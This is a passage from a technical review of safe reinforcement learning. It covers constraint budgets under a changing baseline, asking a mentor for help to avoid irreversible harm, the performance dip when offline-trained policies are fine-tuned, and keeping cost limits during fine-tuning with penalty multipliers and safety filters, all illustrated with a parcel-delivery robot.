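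### When the baseline gets worse

Most of these guarantees assume a stable environment, so they don't cover the building work that lowers the slow route's success rate from 0.80 to 0.55. If the operator keeps using the old success rate, the requirement stays at 0.72 per trip, and even the baseline falls short by 0.17.

The basic form of Conservative UCB would not detect this, because it credits each baseline round with the known value instead of the actual result. If the robot had saved 8 units over 100 slow trips, the real budget would run out after another 47 trips, while the algorithm's count would have risen to 11.8. Counting actual results would reveal the shortfall, but the algorithm would still use the baseline whenever it had no budget, and each slow trip would now increase the deficit. The fast route, at 0.85, would reduce the deficit by 0.13 per trip, but the algorithm would never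 allow it because the route's floor is only 0.60.

If the operator measures the baseline again, the requirement falls to 0.9 × 0.55, or 0.495. The slow route then meets the constraint and adds 0.055 to the budget with every trip. But the constraint permits the robot to deliver just under half of its parcels on time, although it was certified to deliver at least 75% on time. The constraint limits only the losses that exploration adds, so an operator who needs an absolute minimum has to set one separately. The new requirement is also below the fast route's old floor of 0.60, so the algorithm would allow any number of fast trips. That happens to be the right decision here, but it relies on a floor that nobody has checked since the change.

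The new measurement also takes time, because estimating the success rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 380 trips. An operator who adds new trips to the old records would react far too slowly. After 1,000 old trips at 0.80 and 100 new ones at 0.55, the average success rate is still 0.78.

Kazerouni and colleagues' method can follow a changing baseline, but only if the change shows up in the information the system receives about each round and the relationship between that information and the reward stays fixed. Wu and colleagues come closer to handling real drift with an algorithm for "adversarial" rewards, which can change arbitrarily from round to round. The algorithm explores only when its total reward is far enough above the requirement, so it always satisfies the constraint, but the constraint adds more to the regret than it does when rewards are stable.

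That regret compares the system with the best single action over the whole period, which is a weak standard after a break. Suppose that halfway through, the slow route falls from 0.80 to 0.55 and the fast route rises from 0.60 to 0.85. Always taking the fast route averages 0.725, while switching at the right moment averages 0.825, so a system that matches the best single route can still do 0.10 worse per trip than one that switches.

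### Harm that a budget can't cover

The budget example assumed that a failed trial loses only one trip. If the trial wrecks the robot, all later trips are lost too. With 1,000 trips still to come, the robot would need to have made 9,000 slow trips beforehand to keep its total from falling below 90% of the baseline's. Even then, the constraint would allow a trial that wrecks the robot. A budget measured in deliveries gives no protection if the trial might injure a person.

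Garcelon and colleagues' main result excludes such cases by assuming that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. Their regret bound depends on the longest expected time this can take. If the system can enter a state it can't leave, that time is infinite and the bound is useless. They leave open whether the assumption is necessary. Methods with fixed episodes assume instead that each episode starts afresh, which is false if a robot was wrecked in an earlier episode.

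*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why some assumption is unavoidable. One action leads to high rewards forever (Heaven) and the other to low rewards forever (Hell), and the agent can't tell which is which. If it tries one, it may never recover, and if it tries neither, it may miss the high rewards. Some theories avoid this difficulty by judging the agent only on what it could still have achieved after its mistakes. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

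### Handing control to a mentor

An agent can avoid some of these experiments if someone else already knows what is safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that can hand control to a mentor, such as a human or a policy with a good safety record. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities as it learns. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

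To decide whether to ask for help, the agent randomly draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. The mentor takes over for that step if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

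They also prove a limit on the chance that the agent causes something that has never happened before, such as a fall from the loading dock. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the fall, after which all rewards are zero. Since no fall has happened, no observation favours the true model over this one. If β is high enough to include it, any action that causes a fall has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent ever causes the first fall is at most

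(1 − β) / initial probability of the model with the fall

The designers don't have to anticipate the fall, but the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the model's initial probability is one in a million, keeping the chance of the fall below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. At β = 0.95, the formula gives no protection.

The agent is an idealisation, since the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. The theorems also don't establish how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The true environment has to be among the agent's models, but a model can include changes over time, so drift or an abrupt change doesn't necessarily invalidate the result. The protection covers only events that haven't happened before. If the robot has often crossed a yard whose ground has now turned to mud without any visible sign, the theorem doesn't prevent it from crossing again.

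### How often the agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and a wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks far fewer than 10,000 questions has to guess nearly every time. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

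The prospects improve if a mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that reusing the mentor's action from a nearby situation adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that standard methods can learn. Their algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. It always asks when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the predicted action. Because learning limits the number of mistakes and the distance rule limits the danger of each one, the total added risk approaches zero as runs get longer. The share of rounds with a question also approaches zero.

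The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to sequential tasks with irreversible harm and no resets, in which the agent also has to earn rewards. Apart from constants, the share of steps on which it asks is

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With two dimensions and a million steps, the agent asks on about 10% of steps. With ten dimensions, it asks on about 53%, and getting down to 10% would take 10²² steps. The average loss relative to the mentor shrinks at about the same slow rate. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions, which would suit a policy trained on old records, but their agent starts with no data. It also has to measure exactly how unfamiliar each situation is, and they note that reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs remains a major open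 problem.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the transition probabilities and the mentor's policy stay fixed, which may not hold in a new environment. It also compares the agent only with the mentor. If a human driver knows the site only as it was before the building work, the robot may learn to make the same outdated choices. If the driver notices the mud and starts to avoid the yard, the robot's stored answers are wrong. The robot will mostly keep using them as long as the yard looks familiar, because in familiar situations it asks only at random. Its developers could add ground conditions to the description of each situation, so that a muddy yard would prompt a question. But increasing the description from two dimensions to three would raise the share of steps with a question from about 10% to 18% over a million steps.

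## Why does fine-tuning a pessimistic policy often make it worse at first?

Conservative exploration needs a lower bound on the value of everything the system tries, and few developers can compute one for a large neural network. Developers more often use offline-to-online fine-tuning, in which they train a policy on a fixed dataset and then continue training it on fresh experience. In many experiments, the policy gets much worse as soon as fine-tuning starts, even though the environment is the same, and sometimes it never recovers. The cause is usually the critic, the learned function that estimates the value of each action in each state.

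### The conservative Q-learning objective

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, trains the critic by minimising

α × [average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions] + ½ × average of [Q(s, a) − (r + γQ̄(s′, a′))]²

Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate for action a in state s. The squared term keeps the estimates consistent by pushing each one toward the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′ and the action a′ that the policy would take there. Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the critic, used so that the target doesn't move with every update.

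The first term adds the pessimism, and α sets its strength. Minimising this term lowers the estimates of actions that the policy favours and raises those of actions in the records. If the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the records, the two averages cancel, leaving no penalty.

For a single decision with no later steps, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = average recorded reward − α × (policy's share of a / recorded share of a − 1)

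Suppose 90% of the trips in the parcel robot's records took the slow route, with a success rate of 0.80, and 10% took the fast route, with a success rate of 0.90. If the policy takes each route half the time and α is 0.1, the fast route's estimate drops to 0.50 and the slow route's rises to 0.84. The policy then shifts towards the slow route, which shrinks the penalty on the fast one. The two estimates meet at 0.81, when the policy takes the slow route on 81% of trips.

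The squared term has no data to fit for an action that never occurs in the records, so training keeps lowering that action's estimate as long as the policy gives it any probability. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its estimates, so this can also lower the estimates of good actions.

### How a worse action comes to look better

Estimates that are too low do little harm during offline training, because the policy only uses their order. If every estimate is 0.6 too low, the best action still ranks first. Fine-tuning brings in real returns, which are on a different scale.

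*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) traced the initial dip to this mismatch. Suppose a good action's true value is 0.8, but the critic estimates it at 0.2 and every other action lower still. The policy takes the good action. During fine-tuning, it explores a worse action, which returns 0.4. The critic raises its estimate for that action to 0.4, now the highest, so the policy switches to it and its return falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The policy recovers only after it tries the good action again and the critic learns that action's true value. If the good action's estimate had risen first, the policy would not have switched, but a policy that explores at random can't control the order.

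Nakamoto and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up and place an object, with another object as a distraction. They fine-tuned policies from four offline methods, which all scored about 0.5 at the start. The CQL policy lost most of its skill at first, then recovered while the critic's estimates rose to their true range. The other three methods avoided the collapse but improved slowly.

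### A floor under the estimates

The timing of the recovery suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. A stronger test is to correct the scale of the estimates and see whether the dip disappears. Cal-QL does this by changing the first average in the objective:

α × [average of max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s)) over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions]

V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy from state s. If it is 0.5, lowering an estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 no longer reduces the objective, because the objective uses the larger of the estimate and V_ref(s), which stays at 0.5. The good action's estimate therefore stops falling at about 0.5, so a worse action that returns 0.4 can't overtake it, though one that returns 0.6 still could. Performance can still dip, but in principle this floor keeps the policy from switching to anything worse than the reference policy. With a neural network,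 the floor holds only on average over the recorded states.

Nakamoto and colleagues use the behaviour policy as the reference, because its value can be read straight from the recorded returns. They explain the benefit by splitting the regret in each episode into two parts:

(best possible value − critic's highest estimate) + (critic's highest estimate − policy's true value)

Pessimism keeps the second part small, and the floor limits the first part to the gap between the value of the best policy and that of the reference. If the best policy is worth 0.8 and the reference 0.5, the first part is at most 0.3. If the reference were worth only 0.1, it could be as large as 0.7, so the floor helps most when competent people or programs collected the data.

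In 2023, this one-line change, called Cal-QL, gave the best final score on 9 of 11 benchmark tasks, which included steering a four-legged robot through mazes, working in a simulated kitchen and handling objects with a robot hand. Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 during fine-tuning, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. Average regret over fine-tuning, where 1 is the worst possible, was 0.22 for Cal-QL and 0.41 for CQL. When the hand had to turn a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99.

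Cal-QL's advantage over CQL depended on the data. Nakamoto and colleagues recorded a controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. With this narrow dataset, CQL's performance dropped and did not recover, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With a varied dataset, the two performed alike and the floor almost never took effect.

### Fine-tuning without the old records

Cal-QL keeps training on the old data, usually mixed half and half with the new. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed the old data and found a second cause of the dip. On one kitchen task, CQL's performance fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's performance also fell, then climbed back to roughly where it had started and stayed there.

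The cause has been called a downward spiral. For example, a good action may have a reasonable estimate of 0.5 but lead to a state that the records barely cover, which pessimistic training has left with an estimate of 0.1. If there is no immediate reward and γ is 0.99, the target for the good action is 0.099, and training lowers its estimate from 0.5 towards that. The estimates for earlier actions then fall too. Cal-QL's floor can't stop this because it limits only the penalty, and here the squared term lowers the estimate. Training on old data slows the spiral by keeping the critic close to what it learned before.

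But old data also slow later progress. In three environments, Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning Cal-QL was less efficient than training a new policy from scratch with the old data in its replay buffer. Their method, WSRL, therefore discards the old data and begins with a warm-up, in which the pretrained policy runs unchanged for 5,000 steps. This gives the critic data from a competent policy before any update can damage that policy. WSRL then trains the policy with an ordinary online algorithm, without pessimism.

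WSRL learned faster than earlier methods on most tasks, including methods that kept the old data. On a real robot arm inserting pegs into holes, it raised successes from 13 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which were warm-up. A rival method that learned from scratch with the same records scored 0 out of 20 after 50 minutes. WSRL's performance still dipped at first in simulation. Zhou and colleagues think some of this dip may be unavoidable in tasks where a tiny change in an action can turn success into failure. They call such a recoverable dip "unlearning" and distinguish it from "forgetting", which destroys what the policy had learned.

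### Other remedies and what they assume

Keeping the old data assumes that they remain a good guide and the developer can choose the right mixture of old and new data. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lee and Park, 2026) points out that a fixed ratio trades early stability against final performance. Its method changes the mixture during training and favours data that resemble the current policy's behaviour.

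A developer can also vary the caution from one example to the next. Early in fine-tuning, the policy still behaves much as the records do, so when an example was collected is a poor guide to how cautiously to treat it. DARE, the method in *From Static Constraints to Dynamic Adaptation* (2026), instead compares each example with a model of the recorded behaviour, then applies the cautious rule to examples that fit and a looser rule to the rest. On standard benchmarks, fine-tuning became more stable and reached higher scores. The method assumes that the examples resembling the recorded behaviour are the ones that need caution.

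Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, go furthest by training no critic offline. They argue that an offline critic becomes pessimistic even without an explicit penalty, because most recorded attempts at hard tasks fail and the squared term carries those low returns back to earlier states. They train the policy to imitate the records, then create a new critic and warm it up on the old data for 0.5% of the total training steps.

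The largest gains came on two difficult simulated tasks. On a puzzle task, one algorithm's final success rate was about 0.7, compared with less than 0.4 with the inherited critic. On several other tasks the two approaches performed about equally. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest why the benefit varies. An inherited critic sped up learning in mazes, where the records covered a wide range of states, but made little difference in some other tasks. Discarding the critic also has a drawback before fine-tuning begins, because the deployed policy then only imitates the people or programs in the records, with no pessimistic estimate of its value.

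Another approach is to wait until fine-tuning to choose how pessimistic to be. Developers with a learned model of the environment often train a policy on the predicted reward minus λ times the model's uncertainty. To find the best λ for fine-tuning, they would have to train and test a separate policy for each value. HiP3, from *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains a pool of policies, from very optimistic to very pessimistic, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them at each step of fine-tuning. In the experiments that motivated this design, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when the task's dynamics and rewards had changed. The approach assumes that the operator can tolerate mistakes by optimistic policies.

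### Whether to rely on the policy or the data

These methods conflict on how to use the old data, and each has benchmark results in its favour. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing between them with a simple comparison of the pretrained policy's average return and the average return in the old data. If the policy's return is clearly higher, fine-tuning should stay close to the policy, using a warm-up or the original pessimistic penalty. If the old data's return is clearly higher, fine-tuning should keep using that data. If the two are about equal, the choice should matter little.

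The experiments tested the rule on 21 combinations of task and dataset, each with three pretraining methods, for a total of 63 settings. Every experiment was repeated with ten random seeds, and the best method of each type was compared.

| Before fine-tuning | Settings | Prediction correct | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than records | 32 | 24 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | not applicable |
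| Records better than policy | 23 | 19 | 1 |

The rule was right in 45 settings, or 71%. Always staying close to the policy would have been right in 27, so comparing returns is informative. Most failures in the middle group were small but statistically significant differences. Using the critic's estimates instead of measured returns cut accuracy to 51% and produced the opposite result in 30% of settings, as one might expect if the critic's scale is wrong.

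The method that learned most efficiently did not always have the smallest dip. Where the policy was better than the records, keeping the pessimistic penalty reduced the early loss, but a warm-up gave better overall results in 27 of the 32 settings. Where the records were better, resetting the network to random values and relearning with the old data beat ordinary reuse of the data in 13 of 23 settings. A reset immediately erases the policy's skill, which is acceptable in a simulator but hardly acceptable in a working robot.

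Li, Ni and colleagues measure the early loss separately from the later gain:

best return reached = return before fine-tuning − largest drop + rise from the lowest point to the best

If a robot's score starts at 0.80, falls to 0.50 and ends at 0.95, it drops by 0.30 and then rises by 0.45. A benchmark that reports only the final 0.95 leaves out the drop.

### How much a nearly correct critic can save

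Repairing the critic's scale would seem to leave little to learn online. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, prove that this isn't always so. They consider a critic whose estimates are all within ζH of the best achievable values, where H is the number of steps in an episode and each reward lies between 0 and 1. In the hardest cases, any algorithm that starts from this critic still needs a number of online episodes proportional to at least

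H³d² / ε²

to bring its average regret down to ε. Here d measures the complexity of the environment. Algorithms that start with no critic can achieve the same rate.

The theorem applies when ε is small compared with the critic's possible error. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.80 for both of the robot's routes and may be off by 0.05. The true values could be 0.85 and 0.75, or the other way round, and the estimates don't show which. The robot would need more than 100 trips on each route to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, as it would without a critic. If there were a third route with an estimate of 0.30, the robot could rule it out at once. The hard cases have no routes that can be ruled out this easily, so the theorem shows that a critic isn't guaranteed to reduce the number of trips, but gives little information about how often it does.

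Li and Zhang also give a condition under which a critic does reduce the number of episodes needed. Each of its estimates must be either exactly right or wrong by at least β. Large errors show up after relatively few trials, so their algorithm can rely on the old estimates where they hold and explore optimistically where they don't. A closed gate nearly meets this condition if it ruins some actions and leaves the rest alone. Gradual drift violates it because many estimates become slightly wrong. Even a closed gate may violate it by slightly lowering the value of distant states from which the robot occasionally heads for the gate. A neural network's estimates are rarely exact anywhere, so in practice the condition is an idealisation.

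### Choosing which policy to fine-tune

Developers usually train several policies offline with different algorithms and settings, and the best before fine-tuning may not be the best afterwards. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) trained 16 candidates for each simulated task and allowed a million online steps in total. Each round of fine-tuning used 4,000 steps for training and 1,000 for measuring the result.

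Performance often stalled, jumped or fell between rounds, even for policies that differed only in their random seed. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore fit a straight line to each policy's latest results and extend it a few rounds ahead, with a margin of error that widens when the results are erratic. In the next round, they train the policy that needs the smallest multiple of its margin to reach the best result so far, which lets them switch to another policy when one stops improving.

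This method averaged 82.3 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best result any candidate could have reached. Using the whole budget on one randomly chosen candidate averaged 64.3, and dividing it equally among the candidates averaged 63.1. Using the best candidate without fine-tuning averaged 28.6, and in one maze that candidate did slightly worse than random actions. The method's weakest scores were 64.6 on a simulated swimmer and 53.6 on a four-legged robot, where candidates showed no progress for a long time, so the method could use up its budget looking for one that improved.

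This search procedure would be risky in live service because it tries candidates that might be good without first testing them against a baseline. It also returns the policy with the highest measured score, and after 200 rounds of noisy measurements, that score is likely to be partly luck. An operator would need to retest that policy on new data before deploying it.

### When the environment has changed too

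Most of this evidence concerns a policy that gets more data from the environment it was trained for. Nakamoto et al. list this as a limitation, and Zhou et al. and Li, Ni et al. each restrict their study to a single environment. "Distribution shift" in this literature often means only that the policy visits different states from those in the records. In that case, the old records are still accurate and the pretrained policy is as good as it was.

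Neither holds after the building work cuts the slow route's success rate from 0.80 to 0.55. If the robot keeps taking the slow route and trains on half old and half new data, its estimate for that route settles at about 0.67, however many new trips it makes. That is above the fast route's pessimistic floor of 0.60, so the robot never switches. With new data alone, the estimate would fall to 0.55 and the robot would switch to the fast route, which is worth 0.85.

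The rule for choosing between policy and data fails here as well. The old records average 0.81 and the policy now achieves 0.55, so the rule favours the records, although the site has changed since they were collected. DARE could fail in a similar way, because a slow trip after the building work looks like familiar behaviour even though its outcome has changed. *TRACER* (Zhang and Yang) addresses this problem by giving each part of the old data a trust weight, based on how well the data cover that part and how far new rewards and transitions differ from it. The proof applies to small problems with finitely many states.

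Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, tested a change of environment with simulated walking robots. They trained policies on data from robots with working motors, then imitated faulty motors during fine-tuning by altering the commands to the joints. They had used a search algorithm beforehand to find alterations that would harm the pretrained policy's performance as much as possible.

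Pessimism obstructs this kind of adaptation in a way that recalibrating the critic can't fix. Suppose a faulty motor delivers only 70% of the force that the policy commands, so the policy has to command 1.43 times as much to get the original force. If a pessimistic constraint keeps commands within 10% of the recorded ones, the motor can deliver at most 77% of the original force. Ayabe and colleagues state a general lemma that when compensation requires actions outside the permitted distance from the behaviour policy, a constrained method can't be expected to learn it from the old data. They therefore drop the constraint during fine-tuning, but put some of the old data in the memory to keep the early stages stable.

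The fine-tuned policies withstood faults better than policies trained only offline, and learned faster than policies trained from scratch. They did best when the faults in the test matched those in fine-tuning, so the method works mainly as preparation for faults that the developer can foresee. Practising with faults could also make a robot worse at walking normally, especially when the frequency of faults rose on a fixed schedule instead of being adjusted to the robot's recent performance.

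*Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fine-tuned a simulated robot's policy under changes in mass and damping, then tested it on unforeseen changes in joint friction and foot length. Its method beat an adaptive form of imitation on almost all of the unforeseen changes, but the imitation method did better on changes that had occurred in training, especially small ones. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more broadly that if a policy will keep adapting after deployment, offline training should preserve its ability to explore and correct itself, as well as make it robust on the first day. HiP3's results are consistent with this, since its optimistic policies adapted best to changed tasks. None of these experiments guarantees a minimum return while the policy adapts.

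### What the dip costs a system in service

A certificate covers a particular policy, so the first update voids it even if the environment hasn't changed. The losses that follow can be large. If the parcel robot's success rate drops from 0.80 to 0.40 for 500 trips, 200 more parcels arrive late. If fine-tuning then raises the rate to 0.90, the robot needs another 2,000 trips to make up for them. Under the conservative constraint of 0.72 per trip, it would also have needed 2,000 slow trips before the dip to build up enough margin.

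The operator can avoid such a collapse by leaving the old policy in charge and giving the learning policy a small share of trips. If that share is 5%, the overall success rate during the dip is 0.78, which satisfies the constraint. The whole system must then make 10,000 trips for the learning policy to get its 500. If the learning policy makes the same mistakes, it loses the same 200 parcels, but the operator has time to stop the experiment and can test each new version before giving it more work. If the operator has also set a limit on harm, the weight on harm needs readjusting during fine-tuning. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen et al., 2026) addresses both this problem and the realignment of the critic.

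Running both policies side by side also helps to explain a drop in performance. Counting late parcels alone can't distinguish a dip caused by fine-tuning from a change in the site. If the old policy still succeeds on 80% of its trips while the learner succeeds on 40%, fine-tuning caused the drop, and the operator can restore the old policy at no loss. If the old policy has fallen to 55%, the site has changed. Restoring the old policy then gives up any chance of reaching 85%, and a temporary dip to 40% is only 15 percentage points below the old policy, instead of 40.

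## Can limits on harm be kept while the policy is fine-tuned?

A robot that learns to deliver more parcels on time may do so by driving faster and hitting more obstacles. The operator can set a limit on such harm, but during fine-tuning has to enforce it while the policy and all its estimates are changing. Developers can build the limit into training as a penalty whose size depends on recent results, or they can let the policy learn freely and add a safety filter, a separate component that replaces the policy's unsafe actions while it runs.

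### A price on harm

The usual training method looks for the policy with the highest

return − λ × (cost − limit)

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of experience, the method updates the price:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured cost − limit))

Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 trips. A shortcut delivers five more of every 100 parcels on time, but raises collisions from 0.5 to 3 per 100 trips. The shortcut is worth taking as long as λ, the penalty per collision, is below 2. If λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.25, λ rises by 0.5 after each batch of 100 trips and reaches 2 after four batches. By then the robot has had 12 collisions, while the limit allowed 4.

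The robot now stops taking the shortcut, and the penalty falls by 0.125 per batch until the shortcut is worth taking again. The robot ends up using it in one batch in five. Collisions then average exactly one per 100 trips, which meets the limit, but each batch with the shortcut has three. A neural network would change its behaviour more gradually, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such oscillations as intrinsic to the method. Some developers train a second network to set a separate penalty for each state, so that the limit holds in every state and not only on average. According to the same paper, this makes the oscillations worse.

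A fixed penalty on harm avoids the oscillations but is hard to set, as Achiam and colleagues found. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried five fixed penalties on a simulated drone. At the tightest of three limits on harm, the drone did more than 16 times the allowed harm under two of the penalties, and under another two it did none but earned less reward.

### Why a cautious policy stays cautious

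Chen and colleagues pretrained a policy under a cost limit, then simply continued training it online, with a multiplier to enforce the limit. In one task, a simulated ball had to circle at speed without leaving a safe zone, and the cost limit was 20. The pretrained policy earned a reward of 166 at a cost of 11. After 100 updates, its reward had fallen to 55 and its cost to 0. After 500 updates, its reward was 177, while a policy trained from scratch had reached 242.

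The main cause, as with the initial dip in reward, is the critic. A safe learning system has a second critic that estimates future harm. Most recorded actions did no harm, so this critic predicts almost none for familiar actions, and pessimistic training deliberately raises its estimates for unfamiliar ones. This pushes the policy toward the recorded actions, even when harm is well below the limit, and away from the unfamiliar actions it would have to try for the estimates to be corrected.

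The multiplier also starts at the wrong value. In the ball task, one offline method ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, whereas fine-tuning needed about 0.65. In the parcel example, a multiplier that started at 1,500 and fell by 0.125 per batch would take some 12,000 batches to drop below 2. A multiplier that starts at 0 is too low, so the policy breaks the limit until the multiplier has risen enough.

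Marvel, a method from Chen and colleagues, corrects the critics before fine-tuning. It freezes the policy and retrains both critics on the old data without the pessimistic penalty, adding a small bonus where the policy is undecided between actions. Chen and colleagues prove that K rounds of retraining multiply the critic's initial error by γᴷ. At γ = 0.99, 500 rounds remove more than 99% of it. The remaining error depends on the amount of data and on how much the policy's behaviour differs from the recorded behaviour.

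To check the repair, they compared the critics' ranking of actions with measured results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal. For situations in the ball task's data, agreement on reward rose from −0.39 to 0.83, and on cost from 0.17 to 0.83. For random situations in a driving task, it rose only from −0.11 to −0.01 on reward and from −0.24 to 0.13 on cost. The repaired critics are thus least reliable in unfamiliar situations, the ones a policy explores when it adapts.

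Repairing only the reward critic brought the ball's final reward to 365, while repairing only the cost critic left it at 64. Repairing both gave 511, and adding the bonus raised this to 604. The reward critic probably matters more because the multiplier is close to 0 when cost is below the limit, which gives the cost estimates little influence.

The second repair makes the multiplier respond faster:

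λ = max(0, K₁ × current violation + running total of violations + K₂ × recent rise in cost)

The ordinary method uses only the running total. In the parcel example, with K₁ = 1, the penalty would jump to 2.5 after the first batch, and the robot would give up the shortcut at once. After one safe batch, the penalty would drop to 0 and the robot would take the shortcut again. Marvel therefore smooths the violations over several batches and strengthens or weakens its response depending on whether recent cost has been above or below the limit.

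### Violations during learning

The table gives the reward at the end of fine-tuning, with the cost in brackets. The cost limit was 20 throughout. Plain fine-tuning also used the faster multiplier, so its results show the effect of not repairing the critics.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 166 (11.0) | 177 (18.5) | 604 (19.8) |
| Ball, running | 262 (3.0) | 132 (23.0) | 307 (5.5) |
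| Car, circling | 265 (14.0) | 142 (24.1) | 341 (19.5) |
| Car, running | 544 (72.0) | 391 (16.9) | 548 (18.2) |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 4.0 (39.0) | 1.3 (0.0) | 5.6 (0.9) |
| Two-legged robot, running | 113 (17.0) | 974 (15.4) | 1,545 (20.0) |

Marvel met the limit in all six tasks. It also earned the highest reward of any method tested in four of them, and close to the highest in the other two. But these results are from the end of fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cost can spike early on. When they pretrained the running car with a different offline method, the policy met the limit before fine-tuning, with a cost of 17. After 100 updates with Marvel, or about 300 episodes, the cost had risen to 60, and by the end it was back down to 19.

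Chen and colleagues accept this risk deliberately. After the repair, Marvel's critics tend to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, which they consider useful early on because it encourages exploration. This optimism is harmless in a simulator, but in service it replaces the pessimism that made the policy safe to deploy, just as the policy starts to change. The multiplier can't provide the same protection, because it rises only after harm has been measured. An operator who wanted Marvel's gains without the spike would have to run the early phase in simulation or have something else prevent the collisions in the meantime.

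A multiplier also doesn't account for harm already done in the current episode. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for robot hands by keeping a running budget. At each step, a fixed offline policy and a learning policy both propose an action, and a critic estimates how much harm would follow from each by the end of the episode. Suppose the limit is 20 and the hand has already used 15. If the estimate is 8 for the offline policy's action and 4 for the learner's, only the learner's fits within the remaining 5, so the system takes it. If neither fits, the system takes the one with the lower estimate.

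Yu and colleagues prove that, if an action fits the budget, the expected total cost exceeds the limit by at most the critic's error. This bound doesn't apply when neither action fits. The critic also learns from online experience, so its error is likely to be largest at the start.

### Letting the policy learn behind a filter

The shield in the diabetes experiment was a safety filter, and it improved results without any change to the policies. If a filter lets through only safe actions in every state, the system is safe whatever the policy proposes, so developers could keep fine-tuning the policy without losing that guarantee.

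*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2025) takes this idea furthest. Its system, RLPD-GX, has a fixed rule that marks each action in each state as allowed or forbidden. When the learning policy proposes a forbidden action, a "guardian" substitutes the nearest allowed one. The critic also uses only allowed actions when it estimates the value of the next state, so its estimates match what the system will do.

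The published version is titled *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), but its theorem shows that the value estimates converge to those of the best policy that obeys the rule, not that the rule forbids everything dangerous. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one allowed action, and a robot already sliding towards the edge of a loading dock may have none.

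Cai and colleagues tested the system on Atari video games. In a submarine game, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative, a learned classifier that blocks actions. Violations still happened, which suggests that the rule did not cover everything the test counted as a violation. The guardian also raised scores, in the submarine game from 1,894 with no guard to 3,062.

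Few physical tasks come with a rule that sorts every action in advance as safe or unsafe. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned world model instead. Before each action, the model predicts the chance that a failure needing human help, such as a broken object, will occur in the next few steps. If the chance is above a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. Both components learn from demonstrations before fine-tuning and stay frozen during it, because failures are too rare to retrain on.

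In three tasks on a real robot arm, the method cut failures by 73.1% during fine-tuning and raised performance by 11.3% on average. The tasks were pushing a fragile object past a wall, pushing an object around an obstacle that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. In four simulated tasks, failures fell by an average of 43.6%, but each task still had between about 880 and 3,400 failed episodes over a million steps. Replacing the world model with a simpler risk estimate raised failures in simulated soccer by 92%.

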